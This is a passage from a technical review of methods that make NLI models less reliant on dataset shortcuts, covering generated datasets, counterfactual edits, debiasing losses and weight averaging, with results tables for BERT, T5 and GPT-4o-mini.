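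Long and complex data still raised Challenge-OOD accuracy after MNLI training, from 56.76% to 58.32%. About two thirds of that gain came from INLI-I, where MNLI training had lowered accuracy the most.

Matching the subject matter to the test set didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.79% on the matched half of MNLI when trained on generated data in MNLI's genres, and 87.88% when trained on the short and simple data, which avoids those genres. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an older and weaker model wrote the genre data. Training on real MNLI pairs gives 90.73%, a much larger gain than either kind of generated data achieved.

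### Keeping only the pairs the model labels consistently

GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes when it labels NLI pairs, so Stacey and colleagues had it predict each generated pair's label eight times. They kept a pair only if all eight predictions agreed.

If the predictions are independent and the model gives a pair the same label 95% of the time, the pair's probability of passing is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%. At 80% consistency the probability falls to 17%, and at 60% to under 2%. The filter therefore removes most pairs that the model is uncertain about, including the correctly labelled hard ones that uncertainty sampling is meant to select, but it can't remove a pair that the model mislabels every time.

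For the long and complex data, the filter raised Challenge-OOD accuracy from 58.61% to 60.87% and lowered Standard-OOD accuracy slightly, from 82.56% to 82.24%. It made almost no difference for the MNLI-genre data.

Without the filter, complex data gave nearly the same results as filtered long and simple data, which scored 58.43% and 82.46%. Scores on individual test sets were also close, such as 50.3% and 50.0% on INLI-I. More complicated prompts therefore helped little until the filter removed the doubtful pairs.

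Most of the filter's benefit comes from INLI-I, where accuracy rose by 11 points, possibly because the prompts for neutral hypotheses sometimes produced sentences that the premise implies. Training on such pairs as neutral would make the model too strict, and the filter would catch many of them. The filter also lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on WANLI and 3.0 on SciTail, as one would expect if the model had become less strict.

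### Generating data without known shortcuts

Earlier researchers generated far larger datasets. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI or MNLI to write a premise, a label and then a hypothesis. They also trained it to give each hypothesis a low probability when the label was wrong. They then removed pairs when a RoBERTa-large model gave the label a low probability.

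The generator had learned the dataset's shortcuts along with the task. To remove them, Wu and colleagues built a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, they used Gardner's *z*-test to find the features that best predicted a label in the data collected so far, then rejected new pairs with those features. The features included single words, pairs of words, hypothesis length, word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only model. This filter rejected about 85% of the pairs from the SNLI generator, so they trained the generator further to avoid such features.

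They tested BERT-base on MNLI, on the hard part of MNLI (the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong) and on HANS.

| Training data | Pairs | MNLI matched | Hard part | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 382,702 | 84.11 | 75.88 | 54.36 |
| All of MNLI plus filtered generated pairs | 744,326 | 85.12 | 78.60 | 62.57 |
| Filtered MNLI plus filtered generated pairs | 744,200 | 83.41 | 79.19 | 67.69 |

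Keeping all of MNLI raised accuracy on every test. Filtering MNLI as well raised accuracy on HANS more but lowered in-distribution accuracy. Filtering SNLI in the same way raised accuracy on the hard part of its test set from 80.3% to 82.8% but lowered it on the full test set from 90.5% to 88.1%.

The benefit was smaller for stronger models. Adding the generated pairs to MNLI raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy by 2.9 points on HANS and by less than one point on the hard parts of MNLI. All these tests target shortcuts that the filter was designed to remove, so the benefit may be smaller on other data.

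### WANLI as training data

Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison, training RoBERTa-large on MNLI, on their own WANLI dataset and on several mixtures. The last column gives the average over eight test sets, including HANS, ANLI, FEVER-NLI and sets converted from question answering.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | ANLI | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 60.4 |
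| MNLI plus Wu's generated pairs | 754,000 | 80.5 | 33.4 | 61.3 |
| MNLI plus edited SNLI pairs | 485,000 | 79.0 | 32.9 | 62.0 |
| MNLI plus WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 36.8 | 65.5 |
| MNLI with part replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 83.1 | 36.5 | 67.5 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 71.4 |

Wu's data added only one point on average, even though it nearly doubled the training set. Training on WANLI alone added 11 points with about a quarter as many pairs as MNLI, and mixing it with MNLI reduced the gain. Replacing part of MNLI with WANLI worked better than adding WANLI to MNLI, which supports Stacey's decision to replace examples rather than add to them.

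The hypothesis alone is less useful for predicting the label in WANLI than in MNLI. With balanced labels and datasets of the same size, a classifier given only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MNLI. But a classifier given only the premise scored 42.9% on WANLI, well above the 33% expected from guessing. The premise alone doesn't help predict the label in MNLI, because each premise is paired with a hypothesis for every label.

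The average gain probably overstates how much better WANLI-trained models are at NLI. WANLI training beat MNLI training by an average of 14.7 points on the five test sets with two labels, compared with 5.0 on the three sets with three labels. A different threshold for entailment can change two-label scores a great deal. On one two-label set, the MNLI-trained model scored 52.7%, which is close to guessing.

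Training on WANLI instead of MNLI raises accuracy elsewhere but lowers it on MNLI itself, which isn't one of these eight test sets. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, trained T5, a Google model, on each dataset and tested both versions on MNLI. With 770 million parameters, T5 scored 90.8% after MNLI training and 81.1% after WANLI training. With 11 billion parameters, the scores were 92.1% and 84.6%.

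### A dataset with 38 kinds of text

Hosseini and colleagues also generated their own dataset, GNLI. They first prompted a version of Google's PaLM 2 to write premises in 38 domains, including legal documents, recipes, song lyrics and YouTube comments. They asked for half of the premises to be short and the other half to be a paragraph long. A second model, with 540 billion parameters, then wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise.

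They taught the second model the task by prompt-tuning it on MNLI. Prompt-tuning here trains only 100 vectors, which go in front of the input, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A fully fine-tuned T5 model with 3 billion parameters had produced dull hypotheses, often copying part of the premise for an entailment or negating it for a contradiction.

GNLI has 684,929 pairs. Three of the researchers labelled 500 of them, and the generated label matched their majority label 80.4% of the time. That figure rose to 89.5% on pairs where all three researchers agreed, so many of the mismatches were on borderline pairs.

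The main test was TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for checking whether a text, such as a summary or a chatbot's reply, is consistent with its source. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above an inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50%.

| T5 parameters | Trained on MNLI | Trained on WANLI | Trained on ANLI | Trained on GNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
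| 60 million | 63.5 | 65.2 | 51.8 | 72.1 |
| 770 million | 77.8 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| 11 billion | 82.8 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Because this score depends only on ranking, a stricter or looser threshold for entailment can't change it. The GNLI results are therefore better evidence of improved inference than a gain in accuracy would be. But GNLI's advantage shrinks as the model grows. At 11 billion parameters, training on MNLI, ANLI and WANLI together does just as well, with a score of 85.7.

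GNLI training lowers accuracy on MNLI only slightly, by about 0.3 points for the largest model, probably because the generator learned from MNLI how to label examples. It raises accuracy on ANLI from 55.4% to 57.9%, still far below the 73.4% that the same model reaches when trained on ANLI.

Data made for a specific task can do better still. The largest T5 scored 88.1 on TRUE after Hosseini and colleagues trained it on TrueTeacher, a set of machine-written summaries that a language model had labelled for consistency. Training data that matched the task helped this model, although matching the genre hadn't helped GPT-4o-mini on MNLI.

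According to Stacey and colleagues, GNLI needs about 300,000 examples to work well. They estimate that training GPT-4o-mini would cost about $340 on all of GNLI, about $300 on Wu's data and about $55 on WANLI. A developer starting from a strong model can run a much cheaper first experiment with 1,500 generated pairs.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Stacey and Rei used knowledge distillation, training a smaller student model to reproduce a larger teacher's predictions on generated text rather than giving the text fixed labels. If the teacher gives a pair a 55% chance of being an entailment and a 40% chance of being neutral, the student can learn that the pair is borderline instead of learning only "entailment".

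Stacey and Rei had the student imitate the teacher on generated examples that resembled the target data, and gave extra weight to training examples similar to that data. For a DeBERTa student trained on SNLI, this raised accuracy by 1.2 points to 85.8% on the matched half of MNLI and by 1.4 points to 86.2% on the mismatched half. GPT-4o-mini gained about as much, 0.95 and 1.42 points, from short and simple data. Stacey and Rei's method also helped on genres it didn't target, which again suggests that a close match to the test domain isn't essential.

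### Editing existing pairs

A counterfactual edit changes a pair as little as possible while changing its label. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "asleep" and 90 of them are contradictions. If an editor changes the premises of those 90 pairs so that the person is asleep, the same hypotheses become entailments. When the edited pairs are added to the original data, only 90 of the 190 hypotheses with "asleep" (47%) are contradictions, so the word is a much weaker clue that a pair is a contradiction.

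The weakness of this approach is that editors may make only a few kinds of change. If they always alter a colour, a number or a negation, only those words differ between an original pair and its edited version. All the other words appear with both labels, so the model is likely to learn less from them, even though a time or a cause might decide the label in another dataset. The edits can also introduce new clues if, for example, editors usually create contradictions by adding "not".

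Liu's comparison includes one test of edited data, using SNLI hypotheses that a program called Tailor had changed to create pairs with high word overlap. Adding about 92,000 of these pairs to MNLI raised RoBERTa-large's average across eight test sets by 1.6 points. Most of that gain came from one test set, and the other seven improved by an average of 0.7 points. Even on HANS, which targets word overlap, the gain was only one point.

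Simple rules can also produce edits. In Wu's comparison, BERT trained on MNLI averaged 71.2% on a group of adversarial tests. Models trained with synonyms substituted into the hypotheses averaged 71.8%, and those trained with the premise and hypothesis swapped averaged 73.6%. Training on Wu's best generated dataset gave an average of 75.4%.

Other researchers, whose work Stacey and colleagues review, swapped the subject and object within a sentence, which produces counterexamples like those BERT often got wrong in HANS. But a model trained on swapped sentences has already seen one of the patterns that HANS tests, so its HANS score no longer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar pattern.

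### When the test becomes in-distribution

An experiment in Petrov's *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) illustrates this problem. Petrov trained ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million parameters, on SNLI and tested it on a contrast set, which consisted of 14,363 slightly edited pairs whose labels differ from those of the originals. A program made all the edits. Petrov then trained the model further on 20% of the edited pairs and tested it on the rest.

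| Training data | SNLI | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| SNLI, then 20% of the contrast set | 89.3 | 90.7 |

About 1,500 edited pairs were enough for most of the improvement. Petrov also examined 20 errors from before the extra training and 20 from after it. Word overlap seemed to cause 35% of the earlier errors and 10% of the later ones. He concludes that the model had come to rely less on superficial patterns.

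The result is weak evidence of robustness, because the same program produced the extra training pairs and the test pairs. After the extra training, the contrast set was in-distribution, and the model scored about as well on it as on SNLI. The model may have learned either to reason more carefully or to recognize the program's usual edits and how each one changes the label. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one example, the premise describes friends hiking up a rocky mountain trail, and the hypothesis "Some people are hiking on a forest trail" is labeled a contradiction, although a mountain trail can run through a forest.

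Such a gain may not carry over to other test sets. In Liu's experiments, adding 208,000 FEVER-NLI pairs to MNLI raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on FEVER-NLI by 8.6 points but didn't change its average on the seven other test sets. Petrov's model would need a similar check, on contrast sets made by people or a different program.

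## Changing the training loss to discount shortcuts

A developer who controls the training code can keep the whole dataset and change how much the model learns from each pair. Most such methods start with a bias model, a weak model that can use only the shortcut. If the bias model labels a pair correctly, the main model could use the same shortcut to do so, so the training loss gives that pair less weight.

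### Building a bias model

The simplest bias model for NLI is a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a linear classifier with five features for the word-overlap rules that HANS tests. The features include whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and how close the two sentences' words are in meaning.

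Clark and colleagues trained the bias model first and then froze it. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained both models together, but stopped the bias model's own loss from changing the main model. Both groups discarded the bias model before testing.

### Product of experts

The best-known way to combine the two models is a product of experts. During training, it adds their log-probabilities for each label and normalizes the result. If the main model gives label *y* probability *p*<sub>y</sub> and the bias model gives it *b*<sub>y</sub>, the combined probability and the loss are:

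- *c*<sub>y</sub> = *p*<sub>y</sub>*b*<sub>y</sub> / Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub>, with the sum over all three labels
- loss = −ln *c*<sub>y</sub>, where *y* is the correct label

The gradient of this loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is *c*<sub>y</sub> − 1. Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, while the bias model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

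| Training | Combined probability of the correct label | Loss | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a bias model | 0.33 | 1.10 | −0.67 |
| Product of experts, shortcut right | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Product of experts, shortcut wrong | 0.10 | 2.30 | −0.90 |

The model now learns less than a third as much as before from a pair on which the shortcut works, and about a third more from a pair on which it fails.

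Suppose 100 pairs contain the same clue, and it points to the right label in 80 of them, so the bias model is accurate when it gives that label a probability of 0.8. In ordinary training, those 80 pairs push up the label's score with a total strength of 53, and the 20 exceptions push it down by 7, so the model learns the clue. With a product of experts, the 80 pairs push the score up by 0.2 each and the exceptions push it down by 0.8 each. Both totals are 16, so they cancel out and the main model isn't pushed to learn the clue.

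This balance requires the bias model's confidence to be accurate. If it assigned 0.95 confidence to a clue that is right 80% of the time, the totals would be 4 and 19, and the main model would learn to avoid the clue's label even when that label is correct. The bias model trains on the same pairs, so overfitting could easily make it overconfident.

Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic justification. If the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known, then:

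*p*(label | example) ∝ *p*(label | rest) × *p*(label | shortcut) / *p*(label)

MNLI's labels are about equally common, so the last term makes no difference. The bias model supplies *p*(label | shortcut), which should leave the main model to learn *p*(label | rest).

They tested what happens when the independence assumption fails. They added a digit to the start of MNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the correct label, and another to the end that showed whether the first digit was reliable. The bias model saw only the first digit. When that digit was unreliable, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, although an unbiased model would give 33%. The main model had learned to cancel the bias model's contribution during training, and it continued to do so at test time, when the bias model was removed.

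Their solution, the learned-mixin, multiplies the bias model's log-probabilities by a weight that the main model sets for each example. This raised the probability to 34.5%, close to the unbiased value. But the main model can set the weight near zero and learn the shortcut itself, so they added a version with a penalty that discourages this.

### Reweighting and focal loss

A simpler method multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by 1 − *b*<sub>y</sub>, where *b*<sub>y</sub> is the bias model's probability for the correct label. Debiased focal loss, which Mahabadi and colleagues proposed, raises this weight to a power:

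loss = −(1 − *b*<sub>y</sub>)<sup>*γ*</sup> ln *p*<sub>y</sub>

Setting *γ* = 0 gives ordinary training, and *γ* = 1 gives simple reweighting. Mahabadi and colleagues normally used *γ* = 2, which weights a pair at 0.04 when the bias model gives it 0.8 and at 0.81 when the bias model gives it 0.1.

Reweighting depends on the bias model doing much better on some pairs than on others. In another of Clark's experiments, the added digit matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it helped rule out one label but didn't help distinguish between the other two. The bias model assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every pair, which made the weights nearly equal. Reweighting raised accuracy on data with random digits from 68.1% to 70.4%, while a product of experts raised it to 77.3%. Training without the clue gave 78.9%.

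### Confidence regularization

All these losses reduce what the model learns from pairs that the bias model can solve, which can lower in-distribution accuracy. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tried to avoid this drop by reducing the model's confidence on those pairs instead of reducing the pairs' influence on training.

They first trained an ordinary BERT model, the teacher, and recorded its probabilities *t*<sub>j</sub> for every training pair. They then softened these probabilities according to *β*, the bias model's probability for the correct label:

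*s*<sub>j</sub> = *t*<sub>j</sub><sup>1−*β*</sup> / Σ *t*<sub>k</sub><sup>1−*β*</sup>

Finally, they trained a new BERT model to reproduce the softened probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and *β* is 0.8, the new targets are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If *β* is 0.1, they are 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06. The new model still learns the right label for an easy pair, but with less confidence.

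The table gives results for BERT-base trained on MNLI, with a bias model that uses word overlap.

| Study and training method | MNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| **Clark and colleagues**, ordinary | 84.24 | 62.40 |
| Product of experts | 82.97 | 67.92 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.29 | 64.00 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 83.97 | 66.15 |
| Reweighting | 83.54 | 69.19 |
| **Mahabadi and colleagues**, ordinary | 84.51 | 61.88 |
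| Product of experts | 84.19 | 66.31 |
| Focal loss, *γ* = 2 | 83.95 | 69.26 |
| Focal loss, *γ* = 3 | 82.76 | 71.95 |
| **Utama and colleagues**, ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 |

Confidence regularization has the best combination of scores, gaining 8 points on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. A product of experts did equally well on HANS in the same study, at 69.2%, but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's matched test set. Most of that loss came from the pairs that the bias model could solve. Adding the bias model back at test time restored accuracy on MNLI but returned HANS accuracy to its original low level.

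Much of the benefit of confidence regularization does not depend on the bias model. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT on the teacher's probabilities without softening them, it scored 64.4% on HANS, achieving about 40% of the full gain.

The method also needs enough pairs on which the shortcut fails. The bias model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on only 12% of MNLI pairs, but on 53% of pairs in a dataset of duplicate questions. For duplicate questions, confidence regularization raised accuracy on reworded non-duplicates only from 9.8% to 19.8%. A product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on real duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%.

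These training losses also lower overall accuracy more for weaker models. On SNLI, Mahabadi's focal loss raised BERT's accuracy by 2.5 points on the hard part of the test set and lowered it by 1.0 on the full test set. It raised the accuracy of InferSent, an older network, by 4.1 points on the hard part and lowered it by 10.7 on the full set.

### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts a dataset contains can't choose features for a bias model. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used a small general-purpose model instead, expecting it to learn mostly shortcuts because it had too little capacity for much else. Their weak learner, a BERT model with 4 million parameters, scored 67% on MNLI.

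They examined 1,000 training pairs that this model got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and "entailment" for 51%, most with many words shared between premise and hypothesis. It had therefore learned two known shortcuts without any guidance.

In another paper from the same year, the developers of confidence regularization used BERT-base trained on only 2,000 MNLI pairs as the weak learner. The table compares both approaches with Clark's product of experts, using Sanh and colleagues' figures. The averages are calculated from the two HANS columns.

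| Training method | MNLI | HANS, rules right | HANS, rules wrong | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.52 | 98.12 | 26.74 | 62.43 |
| Product of experts, 4-million-parameter weak learner | 81.35 | 81.13 | 56.41 | 68.77 |
| The same plus ordinary loss | 83.32 | 94.51 | 41.35 | 67.93 |
| Product of experts, BERT-base trained on 2,000 pairs | 80.70 | 86.13 | 55.20 | 70.67 |
| Product of experts, word-overlap features (Clark) | 82.97 | 64.67 | 71.16 | 67.92 |

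Using weak learners as the bias model gives the same HANS accuracy as using a bias model designed for HANS, but it lowers MNLI accuracy more. Adding a small amount of the ordinary training loss recovers most of the lost MNLI accuracy and, on average, keeps nearly all of the HANS gain.

The HANS averages are similar, but the ordinary model predicts "entailment" for about 86% of HANS pairs, compared with 62% for Sanh's product of experts and 47% for Clark's. These losses may therefore work largely by moving BERT's decision boundary. That would fit Delbari and Pilehvar's finding that a new linear classifier on BERT's existing representations separates the HANS labels well.

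This method can also fail when the weak learner is too capable. When Sanh and colleagues used a weak learner with 41 million parameters, the main model correctly labeled 97% of the pairs that break the HANS rules but only 3% of those that fit them. It scored 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. A larger weak learner labels many pairs correctly and confidently without relying on shortcuts, so the main model gets little training on them. The main model then trains mostly on pairs where the weak learner fails, and it can learn to avoid the weak learner's answers even when they are correct.

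### Protecting the worst group

Group methods measure a shortcut's effect by dividing the data into groups. In group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to MNLI in 2020, there are six groups, one for each label with and without a negation word. Training then minimizes the loss of the group that is doing worst:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>(*θ*)

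Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *L*<sub>g</sub> for the average loss in group *g*. In practice, each group has a weight. At every step, training multiplies each group's weight by exp(*ηL*<sub>g</sub>), then rescales the group weights to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 1.2, a step with *η* = 0.1 changes their weights to 0.48 and 0.52. The group with the higher loss keeps gaining weight until its loss falls.

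Average accuracy barely changes when a model improves on a small group of examples and gets slightly worse on the rest, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. By Yaghoobzadeh's counts, about 7% of MNLI pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis but aren't contradictions. A model that gets 60% of these and 85% of all other pairs right has an average accuracy of 83.3%. If its accuracy rose to 75% on the small group and fell to 84% on the rest, the average would be 83.4%.

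Group DRO needs a group label for every training pair, so the developer must already know the shortcut. Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't need group labels for the training pairs. It trains a model briefly, collects the pairs that the model gets wrong, and then trains a new model, counting those pairs several times. But a developer still needs some validation data with group labels to choose the settings well.

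Korakakis and Vlachos proposed a minimax training method in 2023 in which a second network sets each pair's weight in the loss throughout training. This network is trained to raise the main model's loss by giving more weight to difficult pairs, while the main model is trained to lower it. The method requires neither group labels nor a bias model.

Mislabelled pairs can harm both methods, as they can misclassified sampling, because a good model's predictions don't match the wrong labels and the loss on those pairs stays high. A weaker model makes more real mistakes, so mislabelled pairs would be a smaller share of its errors.

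### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

According to Stacey and colleagues, Ravichander and colleagues found in 2023 that a loss that discounts one shortcut can make the model rely more on others.

In MNLI, about half of the training pairs that are exceptions to the lexical overlap rule fit another shortcut, which treats a pair as a contradiction if the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A loss that gives the exceptions more weight could therefore also strengthen the negation shortcut.

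Mahabadi and colleagues tested whether discounting one shortcut affects another. They trained BERT on MNLI with a product of experts, using different bias models.

| Bias model | MNLI mismatched | Hard part | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.53 | 77.55 | 61.88 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.85 | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Word overlap and syntax | 84.55 | 77.90 | 66.31 |
| Both | 84.39 | 78.61 | 68.04 |

With the hypothesis-only bias model, BERT improved on the hard part of MNLI but lost 1.5 points on HANS. That loss is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation between runs, so it doesn't establish that BERT relied more on word overlap. But the result suggests that each bias model mainly helps against its own shortcut. Using both bias models gave most of the benefit on the hard part and slightly more on HANS, but combining them is a solution only if the developer can name all the important shortcuts.

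A model may also retain a shortcut that it no longer seems to use. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) argues that debiasing can make the shortcut easier to recover from the model's internal representations. If so, a developer who later trains a new head on a debiased model could bring the shortcut back.

### How much do the gains depend on the test?

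The word-overlap bias models incorporate knowledge of the test, because their features describe the rules that HANS was designed to break. Clark and colleagues also used test-set results to choose the strength of the learned-mixin penalty, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. Mahabadi and colleagues tried five values of *γ* to match that procedure. With the chosen value, 3, their model scored 2.7 points higher on HANS than with the default, but 1.2 points lower on MNLI.

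The broadest experiment in Mahabadi et al. has a similar weakness. They trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets, choosing the strength of the correction separately for each dataset using labelled examples from it. A developer with such examples could also have trained on them or used them to adjust the threshold for entailment. With this tuning, both of their losses raised accuracy on all ten datasets outside MNLI, by an average of 1.2 points for focal loss and 1.1 for the product of experts. The largest gain was on SciTail, where the product of experts raised accuracy from 67.6% to 71.4%.

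Ordinary training can match these gains on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues got 69% from BERT-base with their own training program, and larger encoders did better. They also tried HEX, which removes from BERT's representation whatever resembles the output of a simple word-based model. It scored 50.6% on HANS, about as good as guessing, and only 56.3% on MNLI. The gains in the other studies are probably real, since each study compared methods under similar training conditions. But training longer or using a better model may make the correction unnecessary.

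### Newer methods

Interpolated learning, which Korakakis and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the model's internal representations during training. It mixes the representation of an ordinary example with that of a minority example that has the same label:

*z* = (1 − *λ*)*z*<sub>ordinary</sub> + *λz*<sub>minority</sub>

Mixing the two examples weakens the shortcut but keeps the features they share, so the model should learn to rely on those features. Korakakis and colleagues tested the method on autoregressive models and encoders.

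*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to detect shortcuts. It compares the gradient from each training example with the average gradient from a validation set on which the shortcut doesn't work. If the two point in different directions, learning from the example probably won't help on the validation set. The method also measures how much of the gradient comes from the final answer rather than the written reasoning. It combines the two measures into a score *S* and gives the example a weight of exp(−3*S*), so an example with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 0.22. It also removes part of the gradient from suspicious examples.

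They tested it on three artificial tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the label followed a shortcut, such as whether the first number was at least 5. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 67.9 | 19.0 |
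| Group DRO | 73.5 | 36.0 |
| Removing examples the model is sure of | 74.7 | 54.6 |
| Cao's method | 92.5 | 87.9 |

These gains are very large, but they are weak evidence about NLI. The model had only 3.2 million parameters and was not pretrained on ordinary text. Cao's method also had 500 validation examples without the shortcut, a quarter as many as in the training set, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the training set plus those 500 examples.

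Two parts of the method would also work poorly on NLI. SNLI and MNLI training pairs have a label but no written reasoning, so every pair's gradient would come entirely from the answer, and that measure couldn't distinguish between pairs. The gradient-editing step removes a training gradient's component along the validation gradient whenever the two are poorly aligned. This makes sense if they point in opposite directions, but with Cao's settings the step also applies when they are weakly aligned in the same direction, and it then removes the part of the gradient that would have helped.

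### Would these losses help GPT-4o-mini?

The MNLI and HANS results above come from BERT and older networks. In principle, a product of experts would also work with an autoregressive model, because it needs only the probabilities of the three label words, but its effect on a strong model could be quite different.

Suppose a model gives the correct label 0.85 and the others 0.075 each, and the bias model again gives 0.8 to the label the shortcut favours. If the shortcut is right, the gradient on the correct label's score shrinks from −0.15 to −0.02. If it is wrong, the gradient grows to −0.44, about 20 times as strong as when the shortcut is right. The model would stay close to its untuned state on easy pairs, which might preserve some of its accuracy on other datasets. But mislabelled pairs, on which the shortcut often disagrees with the official label, would have much more influence.

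These training losses also can't correct labelling habits that the bias model doesn't detect. A hypothesis-only model can't detect how much support SNLI's labellers require from the premise before they call a pair an entailment. If such habits caused most of GPT-4o-mini's drop in accuracy, discounting clues in the hypothesis would recover little of it.

OpenAI's customers can't run this experiment on GPT-4o-mini because they can't control the training process through the API. A product of experts must combine the two models' probabilities at every training step, and group DRO must change the groups' weights in the loss as training proceeds.

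However, customers can imitate some of these methods by choosing their examples. Including each pair with probability 1 − *b*<sub>y</sub> has about the same average effect as reweighting it. Softened labels are harder to imitate, because a target of roughly 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would take four copies of the pair, two with the correct label and one with each of the others, which would quadruple the cost.

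Reweighting by sampling is inexpensive because the bias model can be a simple classifier that runs on the developer's own computer. It may also select fewer pairs with wrong labels than choosing the pairs that GPT-4o-mini gets wrong. Gururangan's hypothesis-only classifier misclassifies 33% of SNLI's test pairs, while about 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs seem to have wrong official labels. Even if the classifier disagreed with all of those wrong labels, they would account for only about 12% of its errors, compared with 54% of the misclassified pairs that Stacey and colleagues added.

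## Limiting weight changes and training models to explain their answers

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini less accurate on most of the other NLI datasets, so a developer might keep more of its original accuracy by limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. Unlike the loss functions that discount shortcuts, this doesn't require a bias model or a list of suspected shortcuts.

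### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues attribute distorted features to a poor starting head, so they train the head alone first and then fine-tune the whole model. If the head alone can fit the training data, as in the two-number example, full fine-tuning has no error left to correct, so the features don't change. In their image experiments, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution.

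The method may help much less with NLI, because GPT-4o-mini has no randomly initialized head to fix. Training its head first could do harm if the training labels reflect patterns specific to one dataset. The head would then apply those patterns to every input, and the second step wouldn't correct them because they fit the training data.

BERT's head starts with random weights, but its vectors probably don't separate the three labels well before NLI training, so the second step would still have to change the vectors a lot.

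### LoRA and prompt tuning

LoRA limits the kinds of change that training can make. With a rank of 8, the added matrix *BA* responds to at most eight directions in its input and can push the output in at most eight directions. However, a shortcut may need a rank of only 1. To learn the negation shortcut, for example, one row of *A* could detect a negation in the hypothesis and the matching column of *B* could push the output towards "contradiction". The rank also does not limit the size of the push.

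Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter OPT model with LoRA on only 128 SNLI pairs, and it still scored no better than guessing on PAWS. They didn't test full fine-tuning for comparison, so LoRA may have helped somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee robustness.

Prompt tuning changes even less, because it trains only vectors placed in front of the input. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, 100 of these vectors contain 409,600 numbers. Hosseini and colleagues' prompt-tuned model wrote better hypotheses than their fully fine-tuned T5, but this is only weak evidence that prompt tuning preserves more of a model's abilities, because the prompt-tuned model was about 180 times larger.

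With both methods, the developer can remove the added numbers and get the original model back. A system could then use the tuned version for inputs that resemble the training data and the untuned version for everything else, but it would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of input apart.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer with both versions of a model can also mix their weights:

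*θ* = (1 − *a*)*θ*<sub>old</sub> + *aθ*<sub>new</sub>

The weighted average is the untuned model at *a* = 0 and the fine-tuned model at *a* = 1. With LoRA, the average of *M* and *M* + *BA* is *M* + *aBA*, so the developer only has to multiply the added matrix by *a*. Wortsman and colleagues popularised the method in 2021 with image models fine-tuned from CLIP. It improved their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image without reducing accuracy on the training distribution.

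Whether averaging the weights would help on NLI depends on how accuracy changes between the two endpoints. If GPT-4o-mini's accuracy changed in a straight line, *a* = 0.5 would give 88.7% on SNLI and 62.2% on Challenge-OOD, which is only a compromise. Averaging is worthwhile if most of the SNLI gain comes at a small *a*, before most of the OOD loss. This is possible, since a model could learn SNLI's main labelling conventions with a small change to its weights.

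The mixture could also be worse than both endpoints. Juneja and colleagues found that some mixtures of separately fine-tuned BERT models had a high loss on MNLI. A fine-tuned model and its own starting point may be easier to mix, but BERT isn't a working NLI model before fine-tuning, so an open autoregressive model would be a better test. One training run would be enough to try ten values of *a*.

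### Supervising attention with explanations

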